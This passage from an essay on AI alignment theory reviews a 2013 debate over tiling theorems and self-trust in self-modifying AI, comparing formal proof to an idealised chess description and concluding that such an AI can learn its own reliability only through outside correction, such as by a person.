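One post replied to the complaint about relevance by arguing that research on a difficult question has to start somewhere. It compares the theory to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess program, but someone who could not give it would not understand chess well enough to write one. The post admits that self-modifying AI may not be analogous. The argument is a good defence of doing some research of this kind, but it gives no reason to prefer formal proof to the many other starting points. Demski has since changed his starting point to probability,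 and he still thinks that tiling theorems are far from offering concrete advice that isn't obvious.

Another participant in the 2013 discussion took a position between the two sides, holding that a sophisticated agent should be able to look at itself, see that it will change its beliefs as evidence comes in, and judge whether its decisions will improve. It can use rules of thumb, but it should use them because it has evidence that they work, not just because its designers built them in. On this view, much of the evidence for self-trust comes from experience, and the theory is about how to use that evidence.

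The chess program can rely on experience because the rules of chess, not its own evaluation, determine who has won. The reasoner that rechecked its "prime" verdicts with the same quick method had no such independent check. An AI that assesses its own rewrites by its own standards also lacks one. It can learn how reliable it is only if something outside it, such as a person who can correct it, can show it when it is wrong.
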